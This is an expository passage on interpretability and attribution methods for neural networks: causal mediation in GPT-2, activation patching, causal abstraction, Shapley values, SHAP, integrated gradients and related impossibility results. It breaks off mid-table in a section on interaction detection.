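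Pearl therefore spent much of the paper on assumptions that make an estimate possible. For example, it may be enough to measure background variables, such as age, that explain any link between how much aspirin patients would take and how they would respond to it. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) later warned that a natural direct effect is empirically meaningful only if someone can explain how to carry out the intervention it describes.

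A neural network removes most of these difficulties because researchers can rerun it on the same sentence with any component set to any value. They also know every connection, so no unmeasured variable can confound their results. The methods transferred so well because the hardest part of the original theory was estimating what nobody can observe, and in a neural network researchers can observe it by running the model again.

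### Gender bias in GPT-2

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated neurons and attention heads as mediators. According to *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), researchers had been changing activations to study networks since 2017 or 2018, but this work made the causal approach widely popular. The borrowing from causal inference is well documented, because Vig and colleagues credited Pearl for their definitions.

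Vig and colleagues studied how gender stereotypes pass through several sizes of GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They measured effects as proportional changes in this ratio, so the total effect of replacing "nurse" with "man" was 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93.

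To measure the indirect effect through a neuron, they kept "nurse" in the sentence and gave the neuron the value it has when the sentence says "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed "nurse" to "man" and kept the neuron at its value for "nurse". They repeated this on 2,873 sentences, made from 17 templates and 169 professions. The average total effect was 112 in the small version of GPT-2 and 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the model had learned the association in training.

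The total effect measures more than bias. A model with no stereotype about nurses would have a ratio of 1 for "nurse", but it should still give "he" a higher probability than "she" after "man". If its ratio for "man" were also 13.1, its total effect would be about 12. The components with the largest indirect effects may therefore carry the ordinary meaning of "man" as well as the stereotype.

Vig and colleagues tested attention heads with sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", followed by "was caring" or "was screaming". The first ending fits if "she" is the nurse, and the second if "she" is the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and used each head's attention weights as the mediator. Small GPT-2 has 144 heads, and changing 10 of them had as large an effect as changing all 144. The first six heads that their search selected were in layers 4 and 5. Many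 of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so the contributions within that group partly cancelled out.

Vig and colleagues also tested whether effects add up. For heads, the sum of the separate indirect effects differed from the joint effect by 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on the model. For neurons, the separate effects in small GPT-2 added up to 4.0, while changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons work synergistically. Part of the gap may come from measuring effects as ratios. If two neurons each triple the ratio independently, each has an effect of 2, but together they multiply it by 9, for an effect of 8. However, Vig and colleagues reported that their results held with several other measures.

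### Activation patching

The general form of this experiment is called activation patching. The researcher needs two inputs that differ only in the property of interest, such as "The report about the Impressionists" and "The reports about the Impressionists". The output is the model's score for "has" minus its score for "have".

1. Run the model on the singular sentence (the clean run) and save its activations. Suppose the output is 3.
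2. Run it on the plural sentence (the altered run). Suppose the output is −1.
3. Run the plural sentence again, but replace one head's output with the one from the clean run, and let the later layers compute as usual. Suppose the output is now 1.

The share of the effect that the patch restores is

(1 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 2/4 = 50%

In Pearl's terms, the plural sentence is the untreated condition, the total effect of making the subject singular is 4, and the indirect effect through this head is 2. A researcher can also patch in the other direction, from the altered run into the clean one. The output of the patched run minus the output of the altered run is the natural direct effect, which is the part of the effect that doesn't pass through the head. The two directions measure different things, and their results are consistent only when the head doesn't interact with the rest of the model.

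The two can differ greatly when components are redundant. Suppose heads A and B both copy the subject's grammatical number to the end of the sentence, and the output is 3 if at least one of them signals "singular" and −1 otherwise.

| Experiment | Output |
|---|---|
| Clean run | 3 |
| Altered run | −1 |
| Altered run with clean A | 3 |
| Altered run with clean B | 3 |
| Clean run with altered A | 3 |
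| Clean run with altered B | 3 |
| Clean run with altered A and B | −1 |

Restoring either head restores 100% of the effect, while removing either one changes nothing, so together the heads seem to account for 200% of the effect by the first test and 0% by the second. The third patient in the earlier table is the same case, with the drug and the aspirin in place of the two heads. In real models, self-repair can distort the results further.

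A researcher who patches in only one direction could therefore call A "the" mechanism or dismiss it as irrelevant. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing both directions, as earlier interpretability papers had. If restoring A is enough to recover the behaviour but removing it changes nothing, the model must have a backup.

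Pearl also defined effects along a single path. Suppose A affects the output directly and also through a later head C. To isolate the effect through C, the researcher recomputes C's output as if A had its clean value, and patches only that output into the altered run. Measuring a path effect in a network takes one more run, but in people some path effects are impossible to estimate even if the researcher knows the whole causal diagram and has measured every common cause.

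Pearl's definitions don't specify what should count as a mediator, and Mueller and colleagues compare the options. Researchers can search through neurons and attention heads one by one because these are already parts of the model, but they first have to find directions with another method, such as a sparse autoencoder.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Patching can show that a head restores half the effect without showing what the head computes. Causal abstraction is a stricter test. The researcher proposes an algorithm, matches each of its steps to a part of the network, and checks whether changing a step in the algorithm has the same result as changing the matching part of the network.

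*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects causal abstraction to the old philosophical question of when a physical system, such as a brain, carries out a particular algorithm. Its main example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees, who see two pairs of objects and judge whether the pairs have the same relation. The answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise. One algorithm for this task checks whether the objects in each pair match, then compares the two results.

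To test whether a network works this way, the researcher picks a base input and a source input, and swaps one step's result from the source into the base:

| Input | First pair | Second pair | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: circle, circle; star, moon | same | different | no |
| Source: circle, square; star, star | different | same | no |
| Base, with the first comparison from the source | different | different | yes |

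The researcher then copies the activations thought to hold the first comparison from the network's source run into its base run. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now output "yes". Both runs originally gave "no", so merely copying the source's answer would not produce this result. This swap is called an interchange intervention. It is the same operation as activation patching, but here the algorithm predicts the exact output of every swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network's output matches the prediction.

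The formal definition uses two translations. One, τ, turns states of the network into states of the algorithm, and the other, ω, turns changes to the network into changes to the algorithm. The algorithm abstracts the network if, for every permitted change i,

τ(result of the network with change i) = result of the algorithm with change ω(i)

In the usual version, each variable of the algorithm gets its own block of network variables and a function that reads its value from that block. Network variables with no counterpart in the algorithm go into a leftover block (*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, 2026).

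When Geiger's group tested a small network that had learned the task, no groups of neurons matched the algorithm's steps. They found a match after rotating the activations. Their method, distributed alignment search, learns the rotation:

1. Rotate the base activation and the source activation with the same matrix.
2. Replace some entries of the rotated base activation with those of the source.
3. Rotate the result back and let the remaining layers run.
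4. Adjust the matrix so that the outputs match the algorithm's predictions more often.

The rotation succeeded where individual neurons failed because features often correspond to directions rather than to single neurons. Adapting causal theory to trained networks largely meant learning this change of axes.

Causal abstraction reached interpretability much faster than causal mediation did. Pearl's definitions of mediation were 19 years old when Vig and colleagues applied them to GPT-2, although large language models didn't exist for most of that time. Theorists published the main definitions of causal abstraction between 2017 and 2019, and Geiger's group was using interchange interventions on neural networks by 2020.

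### States that never occur

Statisticians had to ask how such an intervention could be carried out. In a network this is trivial, because any component can be set to any value, but the resulting state may not be realistic. Y(0, Z(1)) is the outcome for a patient who goes untreated but takes the aspirin they would have taken if treated. Similarly, a patched run combines one head's output for a singular subject with the rest of the model's processing of a plural one. The model may never have been in such a state in training, so its behaviour there may be a poor guide to how it normally works.

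*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a thought experiment to show how a patch can create an effect. Suppose a layer has a number for the subject's gender, −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", which later layers ignore. (The numbers here are invented.) A second number controls the verb, with positive values producing "are" and negative values producing "is". This second number is −0.5 for both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter", because both subjects are singular.

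Suppose a researcher swaps activations along the diagonal, the direction halfway between the axes of the two numbers. The base is (−1, −0.5) and the source is (1, −0.5). Their difference is (2, 0), and the part of it along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding that to the base gives (0, 0.5), and the model writes "The man next to the counter are". The first number only records gender, but swapping along the diagonal converts a difference in the first number into a change in the second. This makes gender appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

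Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had described a related illusion in 2024. In their version, the second direction is dormant, meaning it is inactive on ordinary inputs but affects the output when a patch activates it. They argued that such results misrepresent the model because they rely on a direction that later layers ignore. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that relying on such a direction is not necessarily a mistake, because a genuine representation need not be perpendicular to every direction that later layers ignore. Their argument rules out rejecting all such patches for this reason, but it does not show that a suspicious one is reliable.

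One safeguard is to check whether patched activations resemble ordinary ones. This would detect a dormant direction, but it might miss the example above, because the model does use positive values of the second number for plural subjects. Each part of the patched state can look normal even though the model would never have produced the whole state from that sentence.

### Where to edit a fact

Researchers also hoped that patching would show where to change a model. In causal tracing, a form of activation patching, they take a prompt about a fact and add noise to part of the input so that the model gets the fact wrong. They then restore the original activations one at a time to see which ones bring back the right answer. The results pointed to feedforward blocks in the middle layers, and later methods edited those blocks to replace one fact with another.

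Peter Hase and colleagues tested that inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They found that causal tracing didn't help identify the best layer to edit when overwriting a fact, and that edits could work in layers other than those where tracing located the fact. They then tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing or amplifying a fact. For one of these, tracing results were related to success, but the choice of layer predicted success far better.

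The tracing results can still be correct. Tracing identifies activations that are enough to restore an answer the model already gives, while editing requires a change to the weights that produces a new one. If a fact passes through ten layers on its way to the output, an engineer may be able to overwrite it at several points, including some after the layer that retrieved it. But anyone who uses localisation to justify an edit still has to test the edit itself.

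### Several explanations for one network

Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that two different algorithms can both pass the test on the same network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that there may be more than one way to match even a single algorithm's variables to the network.

Some differences between explanations are harmless because they only concern the level of detail. For example, an explanation of the matching task that includes both comparisons and one that includes only the first, with everything else in a single step, can both be true.

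Other cases are harder to accept. Geiger and colleagues describe a system with two internal variables. The first records whether the first pair matches, and the second is the final answer, computed directly from all four objects. No variable holds the second comparison, but the first comparison and the final answer together determine it. For example, if the first pair matches and the answer is "no", the second pair doesn't match. A researcher can therefore relabel the variables so that the system counts as carrying out the two-comparison algorithm.

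However, simple changes to the algorithm then become complicated changes to the system. To change only the first comparison, the researcher has to fix the first variable and replace the second variable's formula with one that depends only on the second pair. Whether the system "really" makes two comparisons depends on whether we allow such changes.

### Mappings that fit almost any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, took the problem to its limit. Distributed alignment search uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible mapping. They proved that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, given a few further assumptions:

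- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activation in any layer.
- In every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and its layers are in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If every input has its own activation, a complex enough mapping can identify the input and look up the value that the algorithm would have computed. If some activation produces every output, the mapping can send each swap to an activation that gives the predicted answer. The mapping then carries out the computation that the researcher wanted to find in the network.

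The theorem shows only that such mappings exist, so the experiments matter as much as the proof. On the matching task, rotations worked less well in the last layer than in earlier ones, which had seemed to show where the network stores its comparisons. But a flexible nonlinear mapping was nearly perfectly accurate in every layer. Even in a network with random weights, the most complex mapping scored over 80%.

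The second test used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Of the Pythia models tested, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet flexible mappings could match the algorithm to untrained models of every size with perfect accuracy. A model with random weights can't identify who received the mango, so a perfect score in this case was not evidence that the model used the algorithm.

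Two results show that the problem has limits. One proposed algorithm for the matching task, which copies the first object, stayed at about 50% accuracy even with the nonlinear mapping, probably because the mapping was too small to learn it. For sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, test accuracy was low when the training and test sentences used different sets of names, because the mapping had learned something about particular names and not a general way to read the variable.

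Probing researchers had already had this argument about classifiers powerful enough to learn a task themselves, and philosophers had had it even earlier. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that, under a loose enough definition, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation, and John Searle made a similar argument in 1992. David Chalmers and others replied that the system's causal structure has to match the algorithm's, which is close to what causal abstraction requires. Geiger and colleagues point out that the 2025 theorem is in effect a stronger version of Putnam's argument, and that it defeats this causal reply too unless we restrict the mapping. The theorem's discoverers did not mention the philosophical debate, so they seem to have reinvented this warning rather than borrowed it.

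### Restricting the mapping

The obvious reply is to allow only linear mappings. In experiments by Sutter, Minder and colleagues, the accuracy of linear mappings rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible mapping scored near 100% from the start. They think the restriction is reasonable if there is independent evidence that the relevant features are linear. Using causal abstraction to show that the features are linear would be circular, because the restriction already assumes it.

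Requiring the mapping to be linear is also not enough. Sutter, Yao and colleagues demonstrated this with addition in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. A plausible algorithm for adding 27 and 64 has a variable for the carried 1. Swapping in the value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers could not find this variable with rotations. A slightly more flexible mapping, a rotation followed by a linear transformation of two coordinates, produced the predicted answers on problems it was not trained on.

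When they then removed those two dimensions from the model, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. If the model relied on that subspace for carrying, accuracy should have dropped much further, unless other components compensated. A plot of the subspace also suggested that the model did not rely on it for carrying. One direction separated sums with a carry from those without, and a perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by 10. The mapping had combined these two directions, as in the example with gender and verbs. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, which the model does compute, one direction both separated the inputs and controlled the output.

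Geiger and colleagues instead propose that a good explanation should help predict what a system will do on untested inputs, because researchers almost always want to know this. For example, if a child compares shapes and faces by the two-comparison algorithm, she should also succeed with arrows pointing up and down. They cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear mappings helped predict whether a model would answer correctly on variations of a task, such as prices in an unfamiliar currency. Geiger and colleagues still accept that even a strange mapping shows a network carrying out an algorithm in a minimal sense, because the mapping gives real control over the network.

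The failure on new names supports this standard, since it exposed a mapping that ordinary test sentences had not. The addition result shows that the standard has to be demanding. The addition mapping worked on new sums of the same type, but removing the subspace and examining its geometry exposed it. A test on longer sums might have exposed it too, but the experiment did not include one.

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to say exactly what they claim and to check whether their evidence could distinguish it from the alternatives. They use Pearl's ladder of three kinds of question. For a model that refuses harmful requests, the questions are:

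1. Association: do certain activations go together with refusal?
2. Intervention: does changing those activations change how often the model refuses?
3. Counterfactual: for this particular prompt, which the model answered, would a different activation have made it refuse?

Evidence for one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. In a typical case, researchers described an activation patching result as "the" circuit for a behaviour. This was a pilot study that classified claims largely by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates". Many researchers use these verbs loosely, so the estimate is a better measure of ambiguous wording than of false conclusions.

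They also demand identifiability, a requirement that sparse autoencoders often fail to meet. Researchers should state which explanations their evidence can't distinguish, and claim only what those explanations have in common. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no analysis of that data can show that a direction represents sentiment alone. Showing that requires examples in which one changes without the other. Identifiability should matter even to researchers who would judge interpretability only by success on practical tasks, because a method can succeed on a test for reasons that won't hold elsewhere, and knowing which explanations remain possible helps predict when it will fail.

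Researchers can test a counterfactual claim about a named component and a specified replacement value by rerunning the same prompt with that replacement and observing the answer. Vig and colleagues adopted mediation analysis to take advantage of this. Joshi and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe counterfactual claims about a model as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Their point is much stronger for counterfactuals about concepts, such as what the model would have done if it had not considered a request harmful. To run that experiment, a researcher must first know which change to the activations removes that judgment and nothing else.

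## Shapley values and the division of credit

Vig and colleagues found that the separate effects of GPT-2's neurons did not add up to their joint effect. An explanation is easier to use if every input or component gets a share of the credit and the shares add up to the model's output. This division is called attribution. The best-known method comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley solved an equivalent problem in 1953.

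### Dividing the gains of a coalition

Suppose n players can work together in any combination. Let v(S) be the amount that a set of players S, called a coalition, can earn without the others, with v = 0 for the empty coalition. If all the players work together, how should they divide the total?

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, list four requirements for a fair answer:

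- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the same players play two games, each player's share of the combined game is the sum of their shares in the two.

Only one division meets all four requirements, and it is called the Shapley value:

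share of player i = sum, over every coalition S without i, of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here |S| is the number of players in S. If the players enter a room one at a time and each receives whatever they add to the coalition already there, a player's Shapley value is the average amount they receive over all n! orders of entry. The fraction in the formula is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before player i.

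*Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) describes the Shapley value as an advance evaluation of a player's prospects in a game, and Shapley did not intend it as an explanation of anything.

### What two words hide

To apply this to a model, we treat the inputs as players and the output as the earnings. For example, an invented model scores how positive a text is. It gives 0 with neither "not" nor "good", 2 with "good" alone, −0.5 with "not" alone, and −2 with both.

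If "good" arrives first, it adds 2, and "not" then changes the score from 2 to −2, which adds −4. If "not" arrives first, it adds −0.5, and "good" then adds −1.5. The averages are

- "good": (2 − 1.5) / 2 = 0.25
- "not": (−0.5 − 4) / 2 = −2.25

The shares add up to −2, as they should. Štrumbelj and Kononenko show that another calculation always gives the same shares. The words score 2 and −0.5 separately, which adds up to 1.5, but they score −2 together, so their interaction is −3.5. Each word's share is its own score plus half of the interaction, which is −1.75.

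The shares don't reveal that there was an interaction. A second model, in which each word always adds the same amount, gets identical shares:

| Words present | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| "good" | 2 | 0.25 |
| "not" | −0.5 | −2.25 |
| Both | −2 | −2 |

The word "good" has a share of +0.25 in both models, but deleting it lowers the score from −2 to −2.25 in the second and raises it to −0.5 in the first. Someone who sees the positive share might expect the score to fall in both. The share is positive in the first model because the average includes the effect of "good" in a text that contains only that word, which is not the text the reader wants explained.

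According to *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value*, Shapley stated the 1953 theorem for games in which separate coalitions never lose by merging. The words "not" and "good" break this condition because their combined value is less than the sum of their separate values. The theorem also holds without the condition, so the shares are still unique, but they are harder to think of as a fair division of gains.

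### From regression to SHAP

Statisticians were the first to use the Shapley value on models. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) cites proposals from 1987 and 2001 to divide the accuracy of a linear regression among its inputs. In 2004, Keinan and colleagues used the Shapley value to locate functions in biological and artificial networks, which lesion studies also try to do.

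Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the Shapley value to single predictions. Earlier methods hid one input at a time and measured the change, which fails when inputs are redundant. In their example, a model computes "1 OR 1". Hiding either 1 leaves the answer at 1, so both seem irrelevant. Activation patching has the same problem when either of two attention heads is enough to produce the output.

The solution was to look at every subset of inputs. With both values hidden, the answer is 1 in three cases out of four, so the model's average output is 3/4. Knowing either value raises the average to 1. The Shapley value divides the gain of 1/4 equally, so each input gets 1/8.

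Štrumbelj and Kononenko proposed a method based on all subsets of the inputs in 2009 and added the link to game theory in the 2010 paper, so they seem to have partly reinvented the idea before borrowing its theory. The link gave them the uniqueness theorem and a practical shortcut. Thirty inputs have over a billion subsets, but one can estimate the average over all orders of entry from a random sample of those orders.

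Lundberg and Lee extended this method in a 2016 paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*. A year later Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, now one of the most widely used attribution methods. They showed that six existing methods, only three of which used the Shapley value, all produce explanations of the same form, a constant plus one number for each input that is present. They then proved that only the Shapley value gives numbers of this form with three properties:

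1. Local accuracy: the numbers add up to the model's output.
2. Missingness: an absent input gets zero.
3. Consistency: if a model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination, its number does not fall.

One of the six methods, LIME, hides random parts of an input and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. Lundberg and Lee worked out how to weight the combinations of visible parts so that this regression produces Shapley values. Combinations with nearly all or nearly none of the parts get the most weight. With four parts, a combination of one or three gets twice the weight of a combination of two. While writing the paper, they discovered that econometricians already had an equivalent formula, so this part of SHAP was also a reinvention.

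### Integrated gradients

The Shapley value switches each input from absent to present in one step. In *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I* (1968), Robert Aumann and Shapley extended it to games with so many players that no individual matters. Economists later used this version to divide the cost of a project among people who demand different amounts of what it produces.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, applied the same formula to neural networks and called it integrated gradients. It compares the input x with a baseline x′, such as a black image:

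share of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average slope of the output along the line from x′ to x

The slope, or gradient, is how fast the output changes as input i increases, and the average is an integral along the straight line between the two points. This connects to Shapley values if each input is split into a thousand tiny players, each responsible for a thousandth of that input's change. When the players enter in random order, about half of each input's players have entered by the halfway point, so nearly all orders stay close to the straight line.

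Using only the slope at x would miss some effects. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so x would get no credit. The average slope between 0 and 2 is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in x, which is 2, gives 1, the whole change in the output.

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can still divide credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to the input, where the first input is the smaller one, so the first input gets all the credit. The Shapley value switches the inputs one at a time and averages over both orders. The output stays at 0 until the second switch, so each input gets 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice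 between these answers somewhat subjective.

The main practical advantage of integrated gradients is speed. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, so a single order of entry takes 10,000 runs of the model, while integrated gradients needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations in total.

Sundararajan and colleagues explicitly credit Aumann and Shapley, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes both methods as imports. It also notes that the 2017 argument for uniqueness did not cite the existing proofs for the Aumann–Shapley method, and that other researchers had criticised that argument.

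### What it means for an input to be absent

Shapley values depend on leaving players out of a game, but most models can't run with an input missing. Researchers have to put something in its place, and Shapley's axioms don't determine what. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this choice as often the most consequential in the method.

Integrated gradients scales each pixel's credit by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the pixel's difference from the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, black pixels have a difference of zero and get no credit, even if they are part of a black cat.

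SHAP averages the output over many possible values of the absent inputs. Of its two main versions, the conditional one draws values that fit the inputs that are present, while the interventional one draws values regardless of those inputs.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show how the two can disagree. Their model has two inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, which are always the same in the data. It outputs the first and ignores the second. To make this concrete, suppose a lender's model approves everyone from a wealthy neighbourhood and nobody else, and the unused input is the applicant's ethnic group. For an applicant with the values (1, 1), the average outputs are:

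| Inputs present | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neighbourhood only | 1 | 1 |
| Group only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the conditional version, each input gets a share of 0.25 because knowing the group reveals the neighbourhood. In the interventional version, the neighbourhood gets 0.5 and the group gets 0.

The dummy axiom doesn't rule out the first answer, because it applies to the game rather than the model. In the conditional game, the group raises the average from 0.5 to 1 when it arrives first, so it isn't a dummy. The proof of uniqueness is correct for each game, but the researcher chooses between the two games before the proof begins.

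Janzing and colleagues argue that Shapley values should be computed by intervening on a program's inputs. The inputs cause the output, so the values should measure what happens when someone sets the inputs, which Pearl's theory treats as an intervention. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP by the conditional average, but this is difficult to compute, so they approximated it by treating the inputs as independent, which amounts to intervening. Janzing and colleagues consider this approximation correct and reject the definition it was meant to approximate.

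The conditional version can also be useful, because an auditor may want to know whether the lender's decisions follow ethnic lines, regardless of which inputs the program reads. A share of 0 for ethnic group would hide that they do. Intervening also runs the model on impossible cases, such as members of one group in neighbourhoods where none of them live. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues, who showed in 2020 how a dishonest developer could exploit this. Their model discriminated on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the unrealistic ones that SHAP uses, so its explanations looked fair.

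Lundberg and Lee were among those who replied, in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). They accept that neither version is right in general. They say someone checking a program should be "true to the model" and use the interventional version, while someone using a model to learn about the world should be "true to the data" and use the conditional version. In one of the paper's examples, which *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) summarises, the conditional version identified more of the genes that really mattered in patients with a blood cancer.

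This reply is sensible, but accepting it means giving up the idea that the axioms lead to one correct explanation. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option, which uses knowledge of which inputs cause which others and splits each share into direct and indirect effects, much as Pearl split the effect of a drug.

### The objections of Kumar and colleagues

Kumar and colleagues describe the choice between the two versions as a catch-22, and their other objections would remain even if researchers settled it.

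Redundant inputs can change how Shapley values divide credit. Suppose a model multiplies two independent inputs, A and B, that each average zero. When A = 2 and B = 3, the output is 6. Knowing only one of them leaves the expected output at 0, so each gets a share of 3. If a third input, C, is added as an exact copy of B, the conditional version of Shapley values gives A a larger share. A adds 6 whenever B or C comes before it, which happens in two-thirds of the orderings, so its share rises to 4. B and C get 1 each. The model's predictions haven't changed, but the total credit for the information in B has fallen from 3 to 2.

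Products are a problem for Shapley values even without copies. If A = 0.1 and B = 60, the output is still 6 and the shares are still 3 and 3. But raising A by 1 would add 60 to the output, while raising B by 1 would add only 0.1. The equal division is reasonable for assigning credit, because neither input produces any output alone, but it is useless for deciding which input to change.

Shapley values can also mislead when a model has only one input. Kumar and colleagues use the output 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1, so the average output is 0. For someone with x = 1, the output is 2 and x gets a share of +2. The output is already at its maximum, so raising x would lower it, although that person might take the positive share as a reason to raise x.

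They also criticise the additivity axiom, quoting a game theory textbook that calls it "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Adding two games together may mean little in practice. This objection is weaker than the others, because Peyton Young derived the Shapley value without that axiom in 1985, and Lundberg and Lee based their theorem on his derivation.

Finally, Kumar and colleagues question whether the shares help people. They cite a 2020 study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP measures but still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready to use. A 2019 experiment found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct.

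*Towards trustable SHAP scores* argues that most of the early criticisms of Shapley values concern results from existing software, not necessarily the theory. This defense does not cover a later objection from *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), which constructs models for which exact Shapley values give credit to inputs that are irrelevant to a prediction and none to inputs that are relevant. A follow-up, *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), suggests that this happens because game theory allows any coalition to form, while some sets of inputs should not count when we explain a prediction.

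### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether shares of credit can show what a model would do if an input changed. Their paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. The theorem applies to any attribution method with two properties:

- Completeness: the shares add up to the output minus the average output on the baseline.
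- Linearity: if the output is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's share is what it would get from its own function alone.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both. The theorem also makes two assumptions about the setting:

1. The input can vary continuously in a neighbourhood around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood.
2. The set of possible models is rich enough. For any behaviour inside the neighbourhood that the user wants to test for, it must include models that behave this way there and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

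Now suppose a user wants to tell two behaviours apart, such as an output that rises with the input and one that falls. The user sees only the shares. Take the probability of a correct answer for each behaviour, in the worst case over all possible models. The theorem shows that

P(correct if rising) + P(correct if falling) ≤ 1

A coin toss also gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the shares do not guarantee anything better than guessing.

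The proof can be illustrated with one input. Let the baseline be 0 and the current value 10, and suppose the user cares about values from 9 to 11. Completeness requires the input's share to equal the output at 10 minus the output at 0. Model A outputs −1 up to 9 and then rises to 1 at 11. Model B rises from −1 at 0 to 1 at 9 and then falls to −1 at 11. Both output −1 at 0 and 0 at 10, so the input gets a share of 1 in both, although A is rising around 10 and B is falling. The same construction works for any pair of behaviours around 10, because we can always adjust the model's output far from 10 to give the required share. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs.

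Worst cases may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also examined typical cases. They proved that for a family of simple polynomials with a random coefficient, the share has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image, and changed inputs by up to 10% of their range. In almost all tests, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing, both at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to that input. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

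Bilodeau and colleagues state that the theorem has limits. Most attribution methods correctly identify the behaviour of a linear model, and the gradient gives the right answer for a very small change. In SHAP's defence, it was designed to account for the difference between a prediction and an average, and it does this exactly, as in the example with models A and B. But people also use the shares to predict the effects of changes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured benefit.

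The proof does not cover inputs that can only be present or absent, such as the words in the example above. Shapley values can still mislead for these inputs, because the share for "good" in that example had the wrong sign for predicting the effect of deleting it.

They suggest instead deciding what one wants to know and testing it directly. For example, if any of ten pixels in a watermark affects a sufficiently smooth model, about 20,000 runs of the model would detect the effect over 90% of the time, without false alarms. Other researchers have tried to replace the axioms. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) drops completeness and keeps linearity.

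*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of closely correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two inputs carry the same information, equally good models may rely on either one, so retraining a model can change the ranking that is faithful to it.

### Finding interactions with error-correcting codes

If single shares hide interactions, researchers could report the interactions as well, but there can be very many of them. A text of 1,000 words has over 8 trillion groups of five words. Methods that examine every group could handle only about 20 inputs. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reached about 1,000 by using ideas from signal processing and communications.

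SPEX hides words by replacing them with a neutral marker, and writes the model's output as a Fourier transform over the possible choices of words to keep. Each set of words k has a coefficient F(k), and

output = sum over all sets k of F(k) × (−1)^(number of words in k that are kept)

For "not" and "good" the coefficients are:

| Set of words | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Empty set | −0.125 |
| "good" | −0.125 |
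| "not" | 1.125 |
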